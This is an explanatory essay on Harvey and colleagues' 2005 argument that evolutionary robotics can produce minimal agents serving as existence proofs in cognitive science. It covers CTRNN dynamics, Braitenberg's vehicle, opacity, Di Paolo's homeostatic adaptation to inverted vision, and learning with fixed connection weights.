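# Harvey and colleagues on evolutionary robotics as a scientific tool for studying cognition

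## What evolutionary robotics is and where the 2005 paper came from

Evolutionary robotics is a way of designing a robot's control system, and sometimes its body, by repeated selection and random variation. The robot can be physical or simulated on a computer. Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005) argued in *Evolutionary Robotics* that the technique is also a scientific tool, because researchers can use it to produce very simple artificial agents with some basic cognitive ability and then study them as minimal models of cognition. On their account, the method produces whole systems, in which sensors, controller and motors work together in an environment. The experimenter builds in few assumptions about how the behaviour should come about, or at least controls which ones go in.

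Inman Harvey, Ezequiel Di Paolo, Rachel Wood, Matt Quinn and Elio Tuci wrote the paper at the University of Sussex in Brighton for the journal *Artificial Life*. Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics* cites it for the cognitive-science side of the field, as opposed to the engineering side. Here, "minimal cognition" means the simplest behaviour that still raises a question of interest to cognitive science. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, a companion chapter from the same year, Harvey defended starting with such simple behaviour by arguing that most human cognitive faculties existed in other creatures before humans arrived.

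### Networks, robots and genetic algorithms

The 2005 authors trace the method to developments in artificial neural networks, behaviour-based robotics and evolutionary algorithms, which came together in the 1990s.

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and outputs some function of the total. In standard feedforward networks, signals travel only from input to output, and the network in effect computes an answer to each input. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, wanted networks that were more like physical devices, with connections that may loop back and signals that take time to travel. Such networks are harder to analyse, but they can behave in a far wider range of ways.

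Behaviour-based robotics began as a reaction against robots that sensed their surroundings, built an internal model of them, planned and then acted, in a fixed cycle. Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead built robots from simple behaviours, each wired from sensor to motor. Once a simple layer worked, he added a more complex one on top, which could affect the earlier layer only by suppressing or inhibiting it.

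Evolutionary algorithms provided the search method. The best known kind, the genetic algorithm, keeps a population of coded candidate solutions, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. Most genetic algorithms use codes of fixed length, so the programmer decides in advance how many things can vary. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, preferred codes that could grow, so that a search could start with few genes and add more only where they improved performance. Harvey had developed a version of the algorithm for this purpose, in which the population stays genetically similar, like a species, and the codes lengthen only gradually.

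The Sussex researchers admired Brooks's robots but doubted that anyone could keep designing them by hand. In 1992 they argued that a designer who adds a module to a controller must foresee how it will affect every other module, and that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of modules. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Some of these interactions also happen through the outside world, as when one module turns the robot and so changes the sensor input to another. Harvey and colleagues concluded that designing interesting robots required either solving a planning problem too large to compute or performing a creative act that nobody could formalise. Evolution could avoid this difficulty because it needs only a measure of how well the whole robot performs.

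There was little evidence for this forecast about difficulty. The robots in the 1992 experiments wandered about a simulated office using touch sensors, which a competent programmer could easily have made them do. The results showed that evolution could produce working controllers, but not that hand design had reached its limit. A year later Cliff and colleagues, the same three authors, softened the claim a little. In the 1992 heading, interesting robots were "too difficult to design", and in the 1993 heading this became "may be". They also added that nobody should rule out manual design entirely.

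A second disagreement with Brooks matters more for the later scientific use of the method. Brooks had proposed evolving robot programs written in a high-level language. The Sussex group wanted evolution to work on the lowest-level components, because a high-level language carries its designer's preconceptions about which building blocks matter. It also makes the search rougher, with steeper drops in performance between neighbouring designs. The phrase "minimal (or controllable) prejudices" in the 2005 abstract continues this idea, but limiting or controlling prejudices is now a virtue in a scientific model as well as a help to engineers.

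### From Sussex to Lisbon

Harvey's publications on the subject go back to "The Artificial Evolution of Behaviour", a 1991 conference paper listed on his web page, *Inman Harvey*. Dario Floreano, who led similar work in Lausanne, credited Cliff, Harvey and Husbands with introducing the name "evolutionary robotics". The idea had several sources. The 1992 paper mentions a 1987 workshop discussion, an undergraduate thesis at Brooks's institution and Brooks's independent proposal of 1991. According to the paper, though, nobody had yet reported practical results on real robots. By the early 2000s Harvey counted three major centres: Sussex, Floreano's group, and Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, where Randall Beer ran simulation experiments on minimal cognition.

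Before the 2005 paper, Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998) had already argued that the techniques of evolutionary robotics could be used to investigate adaptive behaviour, and that without such studies the field would die out even as a branch of engineering.

The 2005 paper grew out of a talk at a seminar on robotics, evolution and embodied cognition, which Fernando Almeida e Costa and Luis Rocha held in Lisbon from 12 to 15 November 2002. Embodied cognition is the view that intelligent behaviour arises from a body and controller interacting with an environment, not from the controller alone. In *Embodied and Situated Cognition*, Almeida e Costa and Rocha (2005) list the questions they put to the participants. One was whether the field's biological features were only superficial metaphors, since it had borrowed freely from biology but had produced very little of consequence to the natural sciences.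 Another was whether researchers could explain cognition without the concepts of information, representation and symbol.

The Sussex contribution addressed the first of these worries directly. In the abstract of the talk, Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, called the method "potentially a new scientific tool" and proposed using robots to test thought experiments. They listed examples ranging from object recognition to the origins of communication. The article that followed appeared in a special double issue of papers by most of the participants. It concentrates on three examples: adjustment to inverted vision, the origins of learning, and the acquisition of entrainment (the locking of one rhythm to another) during an individual's lifetime.

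### The evolutionary procedure

The experimenter begins with a population of random genotypes. A genotype is a string of numbers, often just 0s and 1s, that specifies one candidate control system. The 1992 experiments used a population of 40.

The next step is to build a controller from each genotype, following rules the experimenter fixed in advance. Harvey distinguishes genotypes that work like a blueprint, with an entry for each component, from those that work more like a recipe, where the finished network may also depend on the surroundings in which it develops. The 1992 genotypes were of the blueprint kind, with a section for every unit in the network that gave the unit's properties and then its outgoing connections. The numbers of input units (one per sensor) and output units (two per motor) were fixed, but the number of units in between could change across generations.

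The controller then runs a robot through a trial, and the experimenter's fitness function turns the robot's behaviour into a score. Choosing this function takes care. Harvey gives the example of a robot that should cross a crowded floor without hitting anything. If it is scored by distance travelled, the usual result is a robot that spins rapidly round a tight circle, which covers a great distance without crossing the floor. The experimenter therefore has to give more credit for fairly straight movement.

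How the scores from several trials are combined also matters. In one of the 1992 experiments, the score depended on the area enclosed by the robot's path, and each robot ran several times from random starting positions. When Harvey and colleagues used the average score as the fitness, the evolved robots did well on average but sometimes failed badly. When they used the worst score instead, the robots had a somewhat lower average but were much more reliable.

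Selection then makes genotypes with higher scores more likely to become parents. Recombination joins parts of two parents' genotypes, and mutation makes a few random changes, on the order of one bit per genotype in the 1992 work. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats. Fifty generations of 40 genotypes require 2,000 evaluations of several runs each, so the Sussex group did most of the early work in simulation. They added noise throughout, partly so that the evolved controllers would tolerate differences between the simulated robot and the real one.

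A robot's score affects only which genotypes the program copies. The score is never fed into the robot's network, and the network does not change in response to it. In ordinary training, by contrast, an algorithm adjusts a network's connections according to its errors. A later robot does better than its ancestors only because it inherited a controller that happens to behave better. If it also learns during its lifetime, it must have inherited the ability to learn.

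### A network that changes in time

The early Sussex networks used noisy threshold units. In later work a favourite choice was the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, in which the activity of each unit changes smoothly and units may feed back on one another and on themselves. For unit i the equation is:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ s(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ, where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here yᵢ is the unit's state, loosely comparable to the voltage of a nerve cell, and dyᵢ/dt is the rate at which that state changes. A unit with a large time constant τᵢ responds slowly. The leak term −yᵢ pulls the state back towards zero when nothing else acts on it. The sum Σⱼ runs over all units j that connect to unit i, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from j to i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The function s maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, and s(yⱼ + θⱼ) is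 the output of unit j. The bias θⱼ shifts the point at which that output rises. Iᵢ is input from outside the network, usually from a sensor. In a typical experiment the genotype encodes the weights, biases and time constants.

Feedback can give even a single unit two stable states. If a unit has a connection to itself of weight 8, a bias of −4 and no outside input, its equation becomes τ dy/dt = −y + 8s(y − 4). The unit is at rest where the leak and the feedback cancel, which happens when y is about 0.17, exactly 4 or about 7.83. The middle state is unstable. At y = 4 the feedback is 8 × ½ = 4, which balances the leak, but a slight push upwards raises the feedback more than the leak, and y climbs to about 7.83. A slight push downwards sends it to about 0.17. The unit returns to either of these outer states after a small disturbance.

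If the unit starts in the low state and receives an input of 5, the low resting point disappears and y rises towards 13. If the input lasts long enough to carry y past 4, which takes about nine-tenths of the time constant, y falls only to 7.83 when the input stops, and stays there. A shorter pulse has no lasting effect, and an input below about 1.07 never carries y past 4, however long it lasts. A successful pulse doesn't change the weight, the bias or the time constant, but the unit's state now depends on a past event, so a network can remember without changing its connections.

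A CTRNN is a dynamical system, a set of variables whose rates of change depend on their present values. Harvey cites a 1993 proof by Funahashi and Nakamura that a CTRNN with enough units can approximate any smooth dynamical system as closely as desired. Choosing a CTRNN therefore does not in itself exclude the behaviour under study, but the proof does not guarantee that evolution will find the right network or that a small one will be enough.

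### Braitenberg's vehicle

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary toy vehicles whose simple wiring produces lifelike behaviour. Harvey uses one of them to explain what he hopes to get from evolved robots. The vehicle has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor connects to the motor on the opposite side. In the dark both wheels turn slowly forward, and more light on a sensor speeds up the wheel connected to it.

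Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left. The left sensor receives more light than the right, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. If the lamp moves, the difference between the sensors changes and the vehicle turns to follow it. This movement towards light is called phototaxis, and people who watch it readily say the vehicle is seeking or chasing the lamp. But the description of the wiring contains no goal, and no component represents the lamp or its position.

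Harvey takes the case to show that an agent can legitimately be described in terms of mechanism or in terms of behaviour and purpose, and that using words from the second description in the first causes confusion. For example, a robot's infra-red detector produces a voltage that depends on the distance to the nearest object, but also on that object's surface and the surrounding light. An engineer who labels the output "distance-to-wall" has already put an interpretation into the description of the mechanism. In later workshop notes, *In Praise of Evolution and Opacity*, Harvey compared the two descriptions to the two ways of seeing a Necker cube, the line drawing that flips between two orientations. Each is valid, but nobody can hold both at once.

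The vehicle shows that a circuit can produce behaviour that invites talk of goals, even though a full description of the circuit doesn't mention them. One can still doubt that the vehicle has a goal in the sense that an animal does, and Harvey himself extends such words to artificial creatures only "cautiously". Evolutionary robotics also separates the description of goals from the description of the circuit, but for circuits too complicated for anyone to design by hand. The experimenter has a purpose in mind when writing the fitness function, such as getting robots to reach the light, while the genotype specifies only weights, biases and time constants.

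## The authors' case: working models as proofs of concept

### One counterexample is enough

Claims about what cognition requires often have the form "nothing can do X without Z". A psychologist might hold, for example, that no animal can find an object that is out of sight without an internal model of it. A single agent that does X without Z refutes such a claim. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey argues that an experimenter who produces the phenomenon using only known physical components, "with nothing up our sleeves", disproves any claim that some further ingredient is essential. Harvey calls such a demonstration an existence proof. It is also called a proof of concept, which *Complexity and evolutionary simulation models in cognitive science* lists among the scientific uses of simulation models, along with generating hypotheses and rethinking theoretical assumptions.

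The CTRNN unit that stays in its high state after a pulse is a very small proof of concept. It shows that a network can retain a trace of the past without changing its connections.

As Harvey himself points out, an existence proof does not show that animals do X in a similar way. Nor does it show that Z is useless, or that a more demanding version of X could be done without it. But a biologist who thinks that bees use Z now needs evidence from bees, and can no longer argue that nothing else could work. Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, recommend using evolution to search for counterexamples to common beliefs in this way. They cite an argument by Dave Cliff and Jason Noble that simple animals do not necessarily use internal representations in vision, since simple evolved machines manage similar behaviour without them. This argument leaves open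 whether the animals do in fact use them.

The inference is valid, so a critic has to dispute either that the agent does X or that it lacks Z.

Whether the agent does X depends on how much the word for X implies. Harvey's list of candidate behaviours runs from learning and memory to desire, fear and the use of language, and a critic can more easily deny that a small robot feels fear than that it learns. Harvey himself concedes that his group's robots do not reason explicitly, which he thinks only humans with language can do. They only behave in ways that suit the circumstances, as if someone had reasoned it out. They therefore do not yet challenge the view that explicit reasoning requires internal symbols. But if a critic answers every new robot by building Z into the definition of X, the claim that X requires Z becomes true by definition and is no longer a claim about how brains work.

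Harvey says that with artificial creatures "we know exactly what is and is not there". This is true of components. If the experimenter's equations contain no rule for changing weights, the weights do not change. But a planning module or an internal model would consist of ordinary components working together in a certain way. Since a large enough CTRNN can approximate any smooth dynamical system, evolution could in principle build one from parts that don't look like one, and only analysis of the finished network can rule it out. Harvey reports that analysis "typically" finds no perception or planning module and no "obvious" stand-ins for external objects, which is weaker than knowing that none is there.

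### Thought experiments that can fail

Philosophers have long used imaginary cases to argue against claims that something is necessary. Harvey does the same with working machines and calls it "philosophy of mind with a screwdriver". He considers the crucial difference to be that his experiments "can fail". A philosopher can stipulate that an imagined creature finds its way home, but a roboticist has to get a real robot home, and a careless assumption about its sensors or the floor may prevent that.

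Building the agent also forces its makers to state assumptions that could stay vague in prose. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) make a similar case for simulation in philosophy generally in *The computational philosophy*. They argue that philosophers should use simulations for many of the same reasons they use thought experiments, that simulations serve some of those goals better, and that writing the code teaches good philosophical habits.

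Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, had already worked on this comparison. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) considers two apparently opposed views of simulations in artificial life, one treating them as computational thought experiments and the other as realistic copies of natural systems. It proposes that a simulation's consequences follow from its premises, as in a thought experiment, but not in an obvious way.

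Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies is transparent. If heavier bodies fall faster, a heavy stone tied to a light one should fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because the pair weighs more, and also slower, because the light stone holds it back. A reader can see the contradiction without running an experiment. But nobody can tell just by thinking what a recurrent network will do when it controls a robot in a noisy room. The researcher has to run the program and then find out why it behaved as it did. The philosopher Claus Beisbart traces the current debate about opacity to Paul Humphreys, who held, roughly, that the path from a simulation's inputs to its outputs is opaque because nobody can know all the computational steps. Beisbart (2021) names Di Paolo and his co-authors among those who had noticed the problem earlier.

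A simulation can provide a counterexample even if its results follow from its premises and so cannot provide new facts about animals. But the program must not give the agent help that it would lack in the physical world. A simulated robot might succeed by exploiting some regularity in the code, such as a perfectly repeatable sensor reading. Jakobi and colleagues guarded against this by modelling only the few interactions between robot and environment that the behaviour needed. They varied everything else at random from trial to trial, so that a controller could succeed only by ignoring it. They also varied the modelled interactions slightly to allow for errors in the model, then tested the evolved controllers on a physical robot.

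### Why a failed run proves less than a success

A single successful run of a genetic algorithm proves that a controller of a given type exists, however unlikely the success was. Failed runs are weaker evidence because a genetic algorithm searches only a tiny part of the space of possible controllers, and which part it searches depends on chance. If several runs all fail, Jakobi and colleagues conclude only that such controllers are hard to find, possibly because none exist. For example, if each run has a one in ten chance of finding a solution and the runs are independent, the chance that 15 runs all fail is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent.

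Their own experiment shows how misleading a failure could be. The robot, about 15 centimetres across, hung from a frame that moved it around an arena as if it had wheels. It had to approach a white paper triangle and ignore a rectangle of the same height and base width, while the lighting varied widely. The group evolved controllers with four types of network. In two of these, which they called GasNets, some units also released a simulated gas that spread and changed how nearby units responded. The idea came from the discovery that nitric oxide acts similarly in real nervous systems.

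All four types produced successful controllers, which the group defined as those that got the real robot to the triangle on at least 30 trials in a row. But the two types without gas needed at least 6,000 generations, while the GasNets with four gases needed 1,000 to 3,000, and many of those with two gases took fewer than 500. If the group had stopped every run after 5,000 generations, it would have recorded only failures for two types of network that can do the task. Because they had only 5 to 15 runs of each type, Jakobi and colleagues treated the differences in speed as suggestive.

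A failure is more informative when the search space is small and researchers have good reason to think that evolution always gets close to the best solution in it. Otherwise, when one of Harvey's experiments fails, as he says they can, it shows only that the experimenter has not produced a counterexample to the claim that Z is necessary. It does not show that the claim is true.

### What the experimenter still chooses

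In the abstract of their 2002 talk, Harvey and colleagues wrote of "minimising the preconceptions and prejudices" in a model and giving evolution "a free hand" to design the network. The wording in the 2005 abstract is more careful: "minimal (or controllable) prejudices". According to Harvey's chapter, the human designer contributes only the mapping from genotype to controller and the selection process that assigns the scores. But elsewhere in the chapter, the designer also picks sensors and motors to suit the task and decides what kind of components the network will have. The designer builds the test environment as well. Harvey acknowledges that these choices are not neutral, writing that there is "no philosophy-free approach to robot design".

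The fitness function depends on the experimenter's view of what the behaviour is. The robots that spun in tight circles satisfied the rule as written, but the experimenter had to judge that they were not crossing a floor, and so replaced one assumption about the behaviour with a better one. No experimenter can avoid such assumptions, because anyone who claims that X is possible without Z has to define what counts as X. The method can, however, reduce assumptions about the mechanism inside the robot, and the claim of minimal prejudice is most plausible there.

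Jakobi and colleagues let evolution set the size and connections of the network, as well as how many individual pixels of the camera image the robot used and where they lay. All of the successful controllers, more than 50, used one or both of two simple strategies that a designer of vision systems would probably not have come up with. In the first, the robot moved until one pixel gave a high signal and another a lower one, and the pixels were placed so that this happened reliably only when the robot faced the triangle. In the second, one pixel lay above the other. As the robot turned towards the triangle, the lower pixel met the wide base well before the upper one met the narrower top, whereas a rectangle's upright edge produced no such delay.

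The comparison between networks also helps show what "controllable" means. If researchers suspect that a result comes from one of their own choices, they can change that choice and evolve again. The two strategies appeared across different types of network and different genetic encodings, so no single network type or encoding explains them. But the group used the same robot, the same pair of targets and the same single-pixel vision throughout. The two white shapes had equal height and base width, so the triangle's sloping sides were almost the only feature that distinguished them. The robots had solved this discrimination, but the result doesn't imply that they could recognise triangles in general.

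Harvey's workshop notes give another reason to take the experimenter's choices seriously. His rule of thumb, which comes with "lots of small print", is that evolution can add at most about one bit of useful information per generation. If that is right, selection contributes at most about 500 bits to a controller evolved over 500 generations. Whatever else makes the controller work comes from the starting population, the components, the encoding and the environment, most of which the experimenter set up.

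### Mechanism, behaviour and the word "representation"

Harvey's rule against mixing the language of mechanism with the language of behaviour keeps the existence proof from being circular. If someone sets out to show how mere matter can produce goal-directed behaviour but includes a "goal register" in the list of parts, the demonstration assumes what it was meant to explain. Harvey compares this to the Beatrix Potter story in which lettuce makes rabbits sleepy because it is "soporific". He wants robot controllers to be described the way an engineer describes a clock, in terms of cogs, weights and a pendulum, with no mention of timekeeping.

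Harvey also uses the clock to argue that a state of mind is not a state of the brain. In dynamical systems theory, a state is the full set of values that the relevant variables have at one instant. A belief or a fear lasts for some time, while those values keep changing. Similarly, a clock can run fast for a week, but no cog is in a state of running fast. People who equate mental states with brain states usually mean something other than an instantaneous state, such as a module holding a steady pattern for as long as the fear lasts. Harvey claims that some robots display mental states with no such pattern anywhere in the controller, so a full explanation has to include the environment and what the robot is doing in it. The triangle-finding robots make this claim easier to understand, though they don't settle whether "mental state" is the right term. When a robot uses two pixels, one above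 the other, neither pixel alone can distinguish the two shapes. The robot distinguishes them by the delay between the two pixels' signals, which arises only while it turns.

Other researchers in artificial life also defend two levels of explanation. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble (2007) argue that a complete account of any agent must explain both how it interacts with its environment and what physical or computational conditions make the interaction possible. They criticise others in the field for claiming to do without this distinction while using agent-centred concepts throughout their work.

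Harvey is strictest about the word "representation", which he uses for a relation with four parts: Q uses P to represent R to S. When a programmer writes a variable called pop_size, the variable is P, the programmer is Q, the size of a population is R, and S is anyone who reads the program, including the programmer. Q and S also need a shared convention. Many Europeans and Americans beckon by bending a raised forefinger towards themselves, while the Turkish sign is a flat hand flapping downwards, and neither gesture means anything to people who have not learned it.

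A neural network has no obvious Q or S. Harvey allows talk of internal representation if an observer first divides the network into modules and treats one as sending messages to another. Most networks can be divided in many ways. One might prefer divisions that leave many connections within each module and few between them, but Harvey notes that the usual division into layers generally fails that test. On this view, saying that a network contains internal representations is shorthand for proposing a particular way of dividing it. Harvey said he knew of no well-defined alternative. *Misrepresentations* (2008) argues that much of the controversy over representation comes from people using the word in different and often incompatible senses.

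This account makes it harder to use the existence proof, as is often done, to show that an evolved controller contains no representations. If representations exist only relative to an observer's division of a network, nobody can establish that the controller has none, because another observer may propose a division on which it does. Harvey can still say that the experimenters put no representations in and that they can explain the behaviour without mentioning any. That challenges the claim that a designer must build representations in, but it does not refute the claim that they evolved without being designed. Wheeler (2005), writing in the same special issue as the 2005 paper, also described evolutionary robotics as a continuing challenge to representational explanation rather than a refutation of it.

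### The price of opacity

Harvey accepts that an evolved controller is usually "complex and opaque", and that it may be impossible to analyse how it works. Elsewhere in the same chapter he describes the creatures' inner workings as visible to the experimenter. Both statements can be true, because a person can read every weight in a network and still not understand what the network does. An opaque controller can serve as an existence proof that a behaviour is possible without some component, such as changeable weights. But to prove that the behaviour is possible without some form of organisation, such as planning, somebody must first work out how the controller operates.

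This is a strong reason to keep the agents minimal, but small networks can still have complex dynamics. Jakobi and colleagues found that, of the networks they compared, their GasNets had the fewest parts and the most sophisticated internal dynamics.

In his 2009 workshop notes, Harvey went further, arguing that a designer may need opacity. He claimed that people will credit a machine with creativity or free will only if its mechanism is complex and opaque, and that evolution can produce machines their designers do not understand. He also doubted that humans could ever fully understand their own brains. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Harvey thinks expecting humans to understand a brain of 100 billion neurons is as absurd as expecting the worm to understand how 302 work. Scientists, unlike worms, pool their work and use instruments and computers, which weakens the comparison.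 His argument is also hard to reconcile with the scientific programme of 2005, in which an evolved agent is useful largely because researchers can analyse how it works.

### Later papers on agents and their designers

Harvey later considered whose concerns a machine serves. *Publications by Inman Harvey* (Harvey, 2024) lists a short 2020 conference paper titled "What Matters? Agent Concerns, Agent-designer Concerns". His 2024 article in *Artificial Life* applies a related distinction to artificial intelligence and existential risk. In its abstract, Harvey credits the cybernetic tradition, which is closer to artificial life, with making the advances in deep learning possible, but argues that researchers have framed the problems of AI almost entirely in the older, computational way, as making tools for people to use. He says such tools have no agency or motivations of their own, so the risks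 "may be blamed exclusively on human users", and the robots "could not care less". This continues a remark in the earlier chapter that the computational approach had produced superb tools but was unsuitable for building autonomous robots. The conclusion about risk is new, and the existence proofs do not support it. Braitenberg's vehicle has no goal in its wiring and will still drive into a lamp. A machine's lack of motives may therefore affect who is to blame for an accident without making the accident less likely.

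## The three example studies and what they showed

### Adaptation to inverted vision

In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down. At first his movements went wrong, but after several days he could get about fairly easily. In a 2000 conference paper, *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo looked for a similar recovery in simulated robots. The robots' connections changed only in response to the activity of individual units, although this kind of recovery might seem to require a mechanism that compares what a person expects to see with what they see and corrects for the difference.

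The robots evolved to perform phototaxis over long periods, approaching one light after another. Selection also favoured robots whose units kept their activity within set bounds. Each controller was a continuous-time network with one addition, homeostatic plasticity, a rule by which a unit's connections change only while its activity is outside those bounds. In outline, the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i changes as follows:

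dwⱼᵢ/dt = p(yᵢ) h(zⱼ, zᵢ)

Here zⱼ and zᵢ are the outputs of the two units, and h is a function of them, such as their product. The factor p(yᵢ) is zero while unit i is within its bounds, so its incoming weights stay fixed. Suppose the bounds are −2 and 2, and a unit receives a steady signal of 0.9 through a connection of weight 4, so its state settles at 3.6. If p is negative above the upper bound, the weight slowly falls to about 2.2, where the state is back at 2 and the weight stops changing. The rule uses no information about the lights or how well the robot is doing.

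After evolution, Di Paolo swapped the robots' left and right vision. In a simplified model of steering, a robot with normal vision turns towards the light at a rate proportional to α, the angle between its heading and the direction of the light. This gives dα/dt = −kα with k positive, so any error in heading shrinks. With the sensors swapped, the same wiring gives dα/dt = +kα, and a small error grows until the robot has turned away. The robot recovers only if its weights change enough to reverse the sign of k. A partial correction does not yet bring it to the light, because k must first pass through 0, where the robot does not steer at all.

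Di Paolo's robots lost phototaxis at first. In most cases this drove units out of bounds, and their connections began to change. Those changes altered how the robot moved, which altered what it saw and therefore the activity of its units. The weights could settle only once the units were back within bounds. After long periods of poor performance, the robots approached lights again. They also eventually adapted to drastic changes in their sensor and motor gains (how strongly the sensors responded to light and the motors to the network).

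The model draws on W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Ashby thought that an organism adapts by keeping certain essential variables, such as body temperature, within limits. In the 1940s he built a machine called the homeostat, which switched to new random settings whenever one of its variables went out of limits and kept them once everything was stable. If 2 per cent of the possible settings are stable, such a machine needs 50 attempts on average. The changes in Di Paolo's robots depended on the activity of the units, so they were not random in this way, but like the homeostat, the robots had no instructions about which arrangement of weights to look for.

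None of this explains why the robot should approach lights once it is stable again. A robot that sat motionless in the dark with every unit within bounds would also be stable, and its weights would never change again. Selection had linked phototaxis to internal stability under normal vision, but recovery after inversion also requires that the units leave their bounds when the robot fails, and that the robot be unlikely to settle into another stable behavior. Di Paolo introduced the inversion only after evolution, so the robots had not been selected for how they responded to it. His qualification "in most cases" implies that some robots lost phototaxis but stayed internally stable, so the failure triggered no plastic change in them.

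Di Paolo called the results promising but preliminary and said the model raised unsolved questions. Eight years later, in *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation* (2008), Iizuka and Di Paolo returned to the model with the aim of "improving the link between internal and behavioural stability". One way to strengthen that link would be to select for instability during failure as well, so that a robot's units stay within bounds only while it approaches a light.

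The recovery also does not show how much the particular plasticity rule contributed. Weights that keep changing for long enough may reach a working arrangement by luck, and the robot will then keep it if its units are within bounds. To find out, an experimenter could compare Di Paolo's robots with robots whose weights change at random but stop changing under the same conditions. If both recovered equally often, the stopping condition would explain most of the recovery, as in Ashby's machine.

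Di Paolo's *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators* describes a related model whose units oscillate faster than the robot behaves and keep their average activity constant whatever input they receive. A unit's average activity therefore cannot serve as a steady internal signal of a light's brightness. Evolution still produced robust controllers that moved the robot toward light by changing their patterns of oscillation. This shows that a robot can follow a light without any unit's average activity tracking it, although the timing or shape of the oscillations could still carry a signal.

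Other evidence suggests that changeable connections are useful when a robot's body or senses change. Researchers in Lausanne found that plastic networks and continuous-time recurrent networks performed similarly on two tasks. But the plastic networks did significantly better when, after evolution, the robots had to readapt their sensing and movement to disruptions that evolution had not prepared them for. The case for changeable connections is weaker when an animal learns where to find food, because its ancestors usually faced the same kind of problem.

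### Learning with fixed connections

In *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour*, Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003) asked whether a robot could learn with connection weights that never change. They extended a task that Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer had studied in 1994. A simulated robot had to find a goal in an environment where a light served as a landmark. The goal was sometimes near the light and sometimes away from it, so the robot had to learn from experience whether to approach the light or avoid it.

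Suppose a robot has ten trials in each environment, and the goal is near the light in half of the environments. A robot that always approaches the light will succeed in half of its trials overall, and so will one that always avoids it. A robot that guesses on the first trial and learns from the result can be right half the time on that trial and every time afterwards, for an average of 95 per cent.

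Yamauchi and Beer had also used continuous-time networks with fixed weights, but they divided the controller into hand-designed modules for particular behaviours and gave it a reinforcement signal, an input from the experimenters indicating when it had succeeded. Tuci and colleagues found that a single network could combine reactive and learned behaviour without such modules or a reinforcement signal. Reactive behaviour, such as steering in response to a light, depends mainly on what the robot senses at the moment. In a learning robot, the same network must also change that response based on what happened earlier.

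Removing the reinforcement signal makes the problem harder. With the signal, the designer decides which events matter and marks them for the network, which only has to use the marks. Without it, evolution must also produce a network that changes its later behavior in response to some ordinary sensation, such as the one it gets on reaching the goal. The experimenters still define success in the fitness function, but the robot has no access to its score.

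One unit with two stable states, like the memory unit described earlier, is enough to show how learning with fixed weights might work. Let L and R be the readings of the left and right light sensors, and let the robot turn left at a rate g(m)(L − R), where m is the state of the memory unit. If g is positive when m is low, the robot starts out approaching the light. Suppose bright light without the sensation of the goal pushes m into its high state, where g is negative. After one unsuccessful visit to the light, the robot turns away from it and keeps doing so in later trials because m stays high. The same sensor readings now make the robot turn the opposite way, although the weights have not changed.

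The networks that Tuci and colleagues evolved may not have used this circuit, but a parallel experiment in Lausanne makes something like it plausible. A robot had to gather information during its first trials in an environment and use it in later ones. The researchers set this task first on a single line and then in a T-shaped maze. When they analysed a successful controller, they could alter the robot's behaviour by changing the activity of a single unit.

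#### The conditions under which learning evolves

Tuci and colleagues were interested in the conditions under which learning evolved, as well as in whether such a network could exist. They could study these conditions because they had not designed the modules or supplied the reinforcement. Tuci's talk on this doctoral research, *An exploration on the evolution of learning behaviour using robot based models* (2003), described simulations of the selection pressures, and the wider "ecology" of the artificial system, that help simple associative learning to evolve.

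The landmark task shows why these conditions matter. If the goal is near the light in exactly half of the environments, a robot that always approaches the light does no better than one that ignores it and searches one side at random. Selection therefore favours paying attention to the light only if the robot can also learn whether the goal is near it. But that ability is useless to a robot that ignores the light, so evolution would have to produce both at once.

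An imbalance between the two types of environment can provide an intermediate step. Let f be the share of environments in which the goal is near the light. A robot that always approaches the light succeeds in a share f of its trials, which is f − 0.5 more than random search. A second robot approaches the light in its first trial and, if that fails, avoids it in the other nine. It succeeds every time in the first type of environment and nine times out of ten in the second, for an average of 0.9 + 0.1f. That is 0.9(1 − f) more than the robot that always approaches the light.

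| Share of environments with the goal near the light | Advantage of approaching over random search | Further advantage of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 percentage points | 45 percentage points |
| 75% | 25 percentage points | 22.5 percentage points |
| 95% | 45 percentage points | 4.5 percentage points |

With a share of 75 per cent, selection can first favour robots that approach the light and then those that learn when not to. At 95 per cent the first step is easy, but learning adds so little success that noise in the trials may hide it. An experimenter can get a similar effect by giving one type of environment more weight in the fitness function. The calculation leaves out much that affects a real evolutionary run, including how easily mutation produces each type of controller, but it shows how a run could fail even though the network can do the task.

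The thesis from which the talk came, *An exploration on the evolution of learning behaviour*, relates this work to James J. Gibson's ecological approach to perception, which treats an animal and its surroundings together. Tuci argued there that methodological difficulties were holding back the ecological study of learning and that artificial agents could complement other methods. Researchers can routinely rerun the evolution of learning in a simulation with one feature of the environment changed, which biologists cannot do with real bees. However, the results apply to bees only if the simulated conditions resemble theirs in relevant ways.

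#### Whether this counts as learning

Neural network researchers often use "learning" for lasting changes in connection weights and "memory" for what recurrent activity retains. By that usage, fixed-weight networks only appear to learn. In *Evolving spike-timing-dependent plasticity for single-trial learning in robots*, however, Di Paolo (2003) cited work by Yamauchi and Beer and by Tuci and colleagues as examples of learning without plastic connections.

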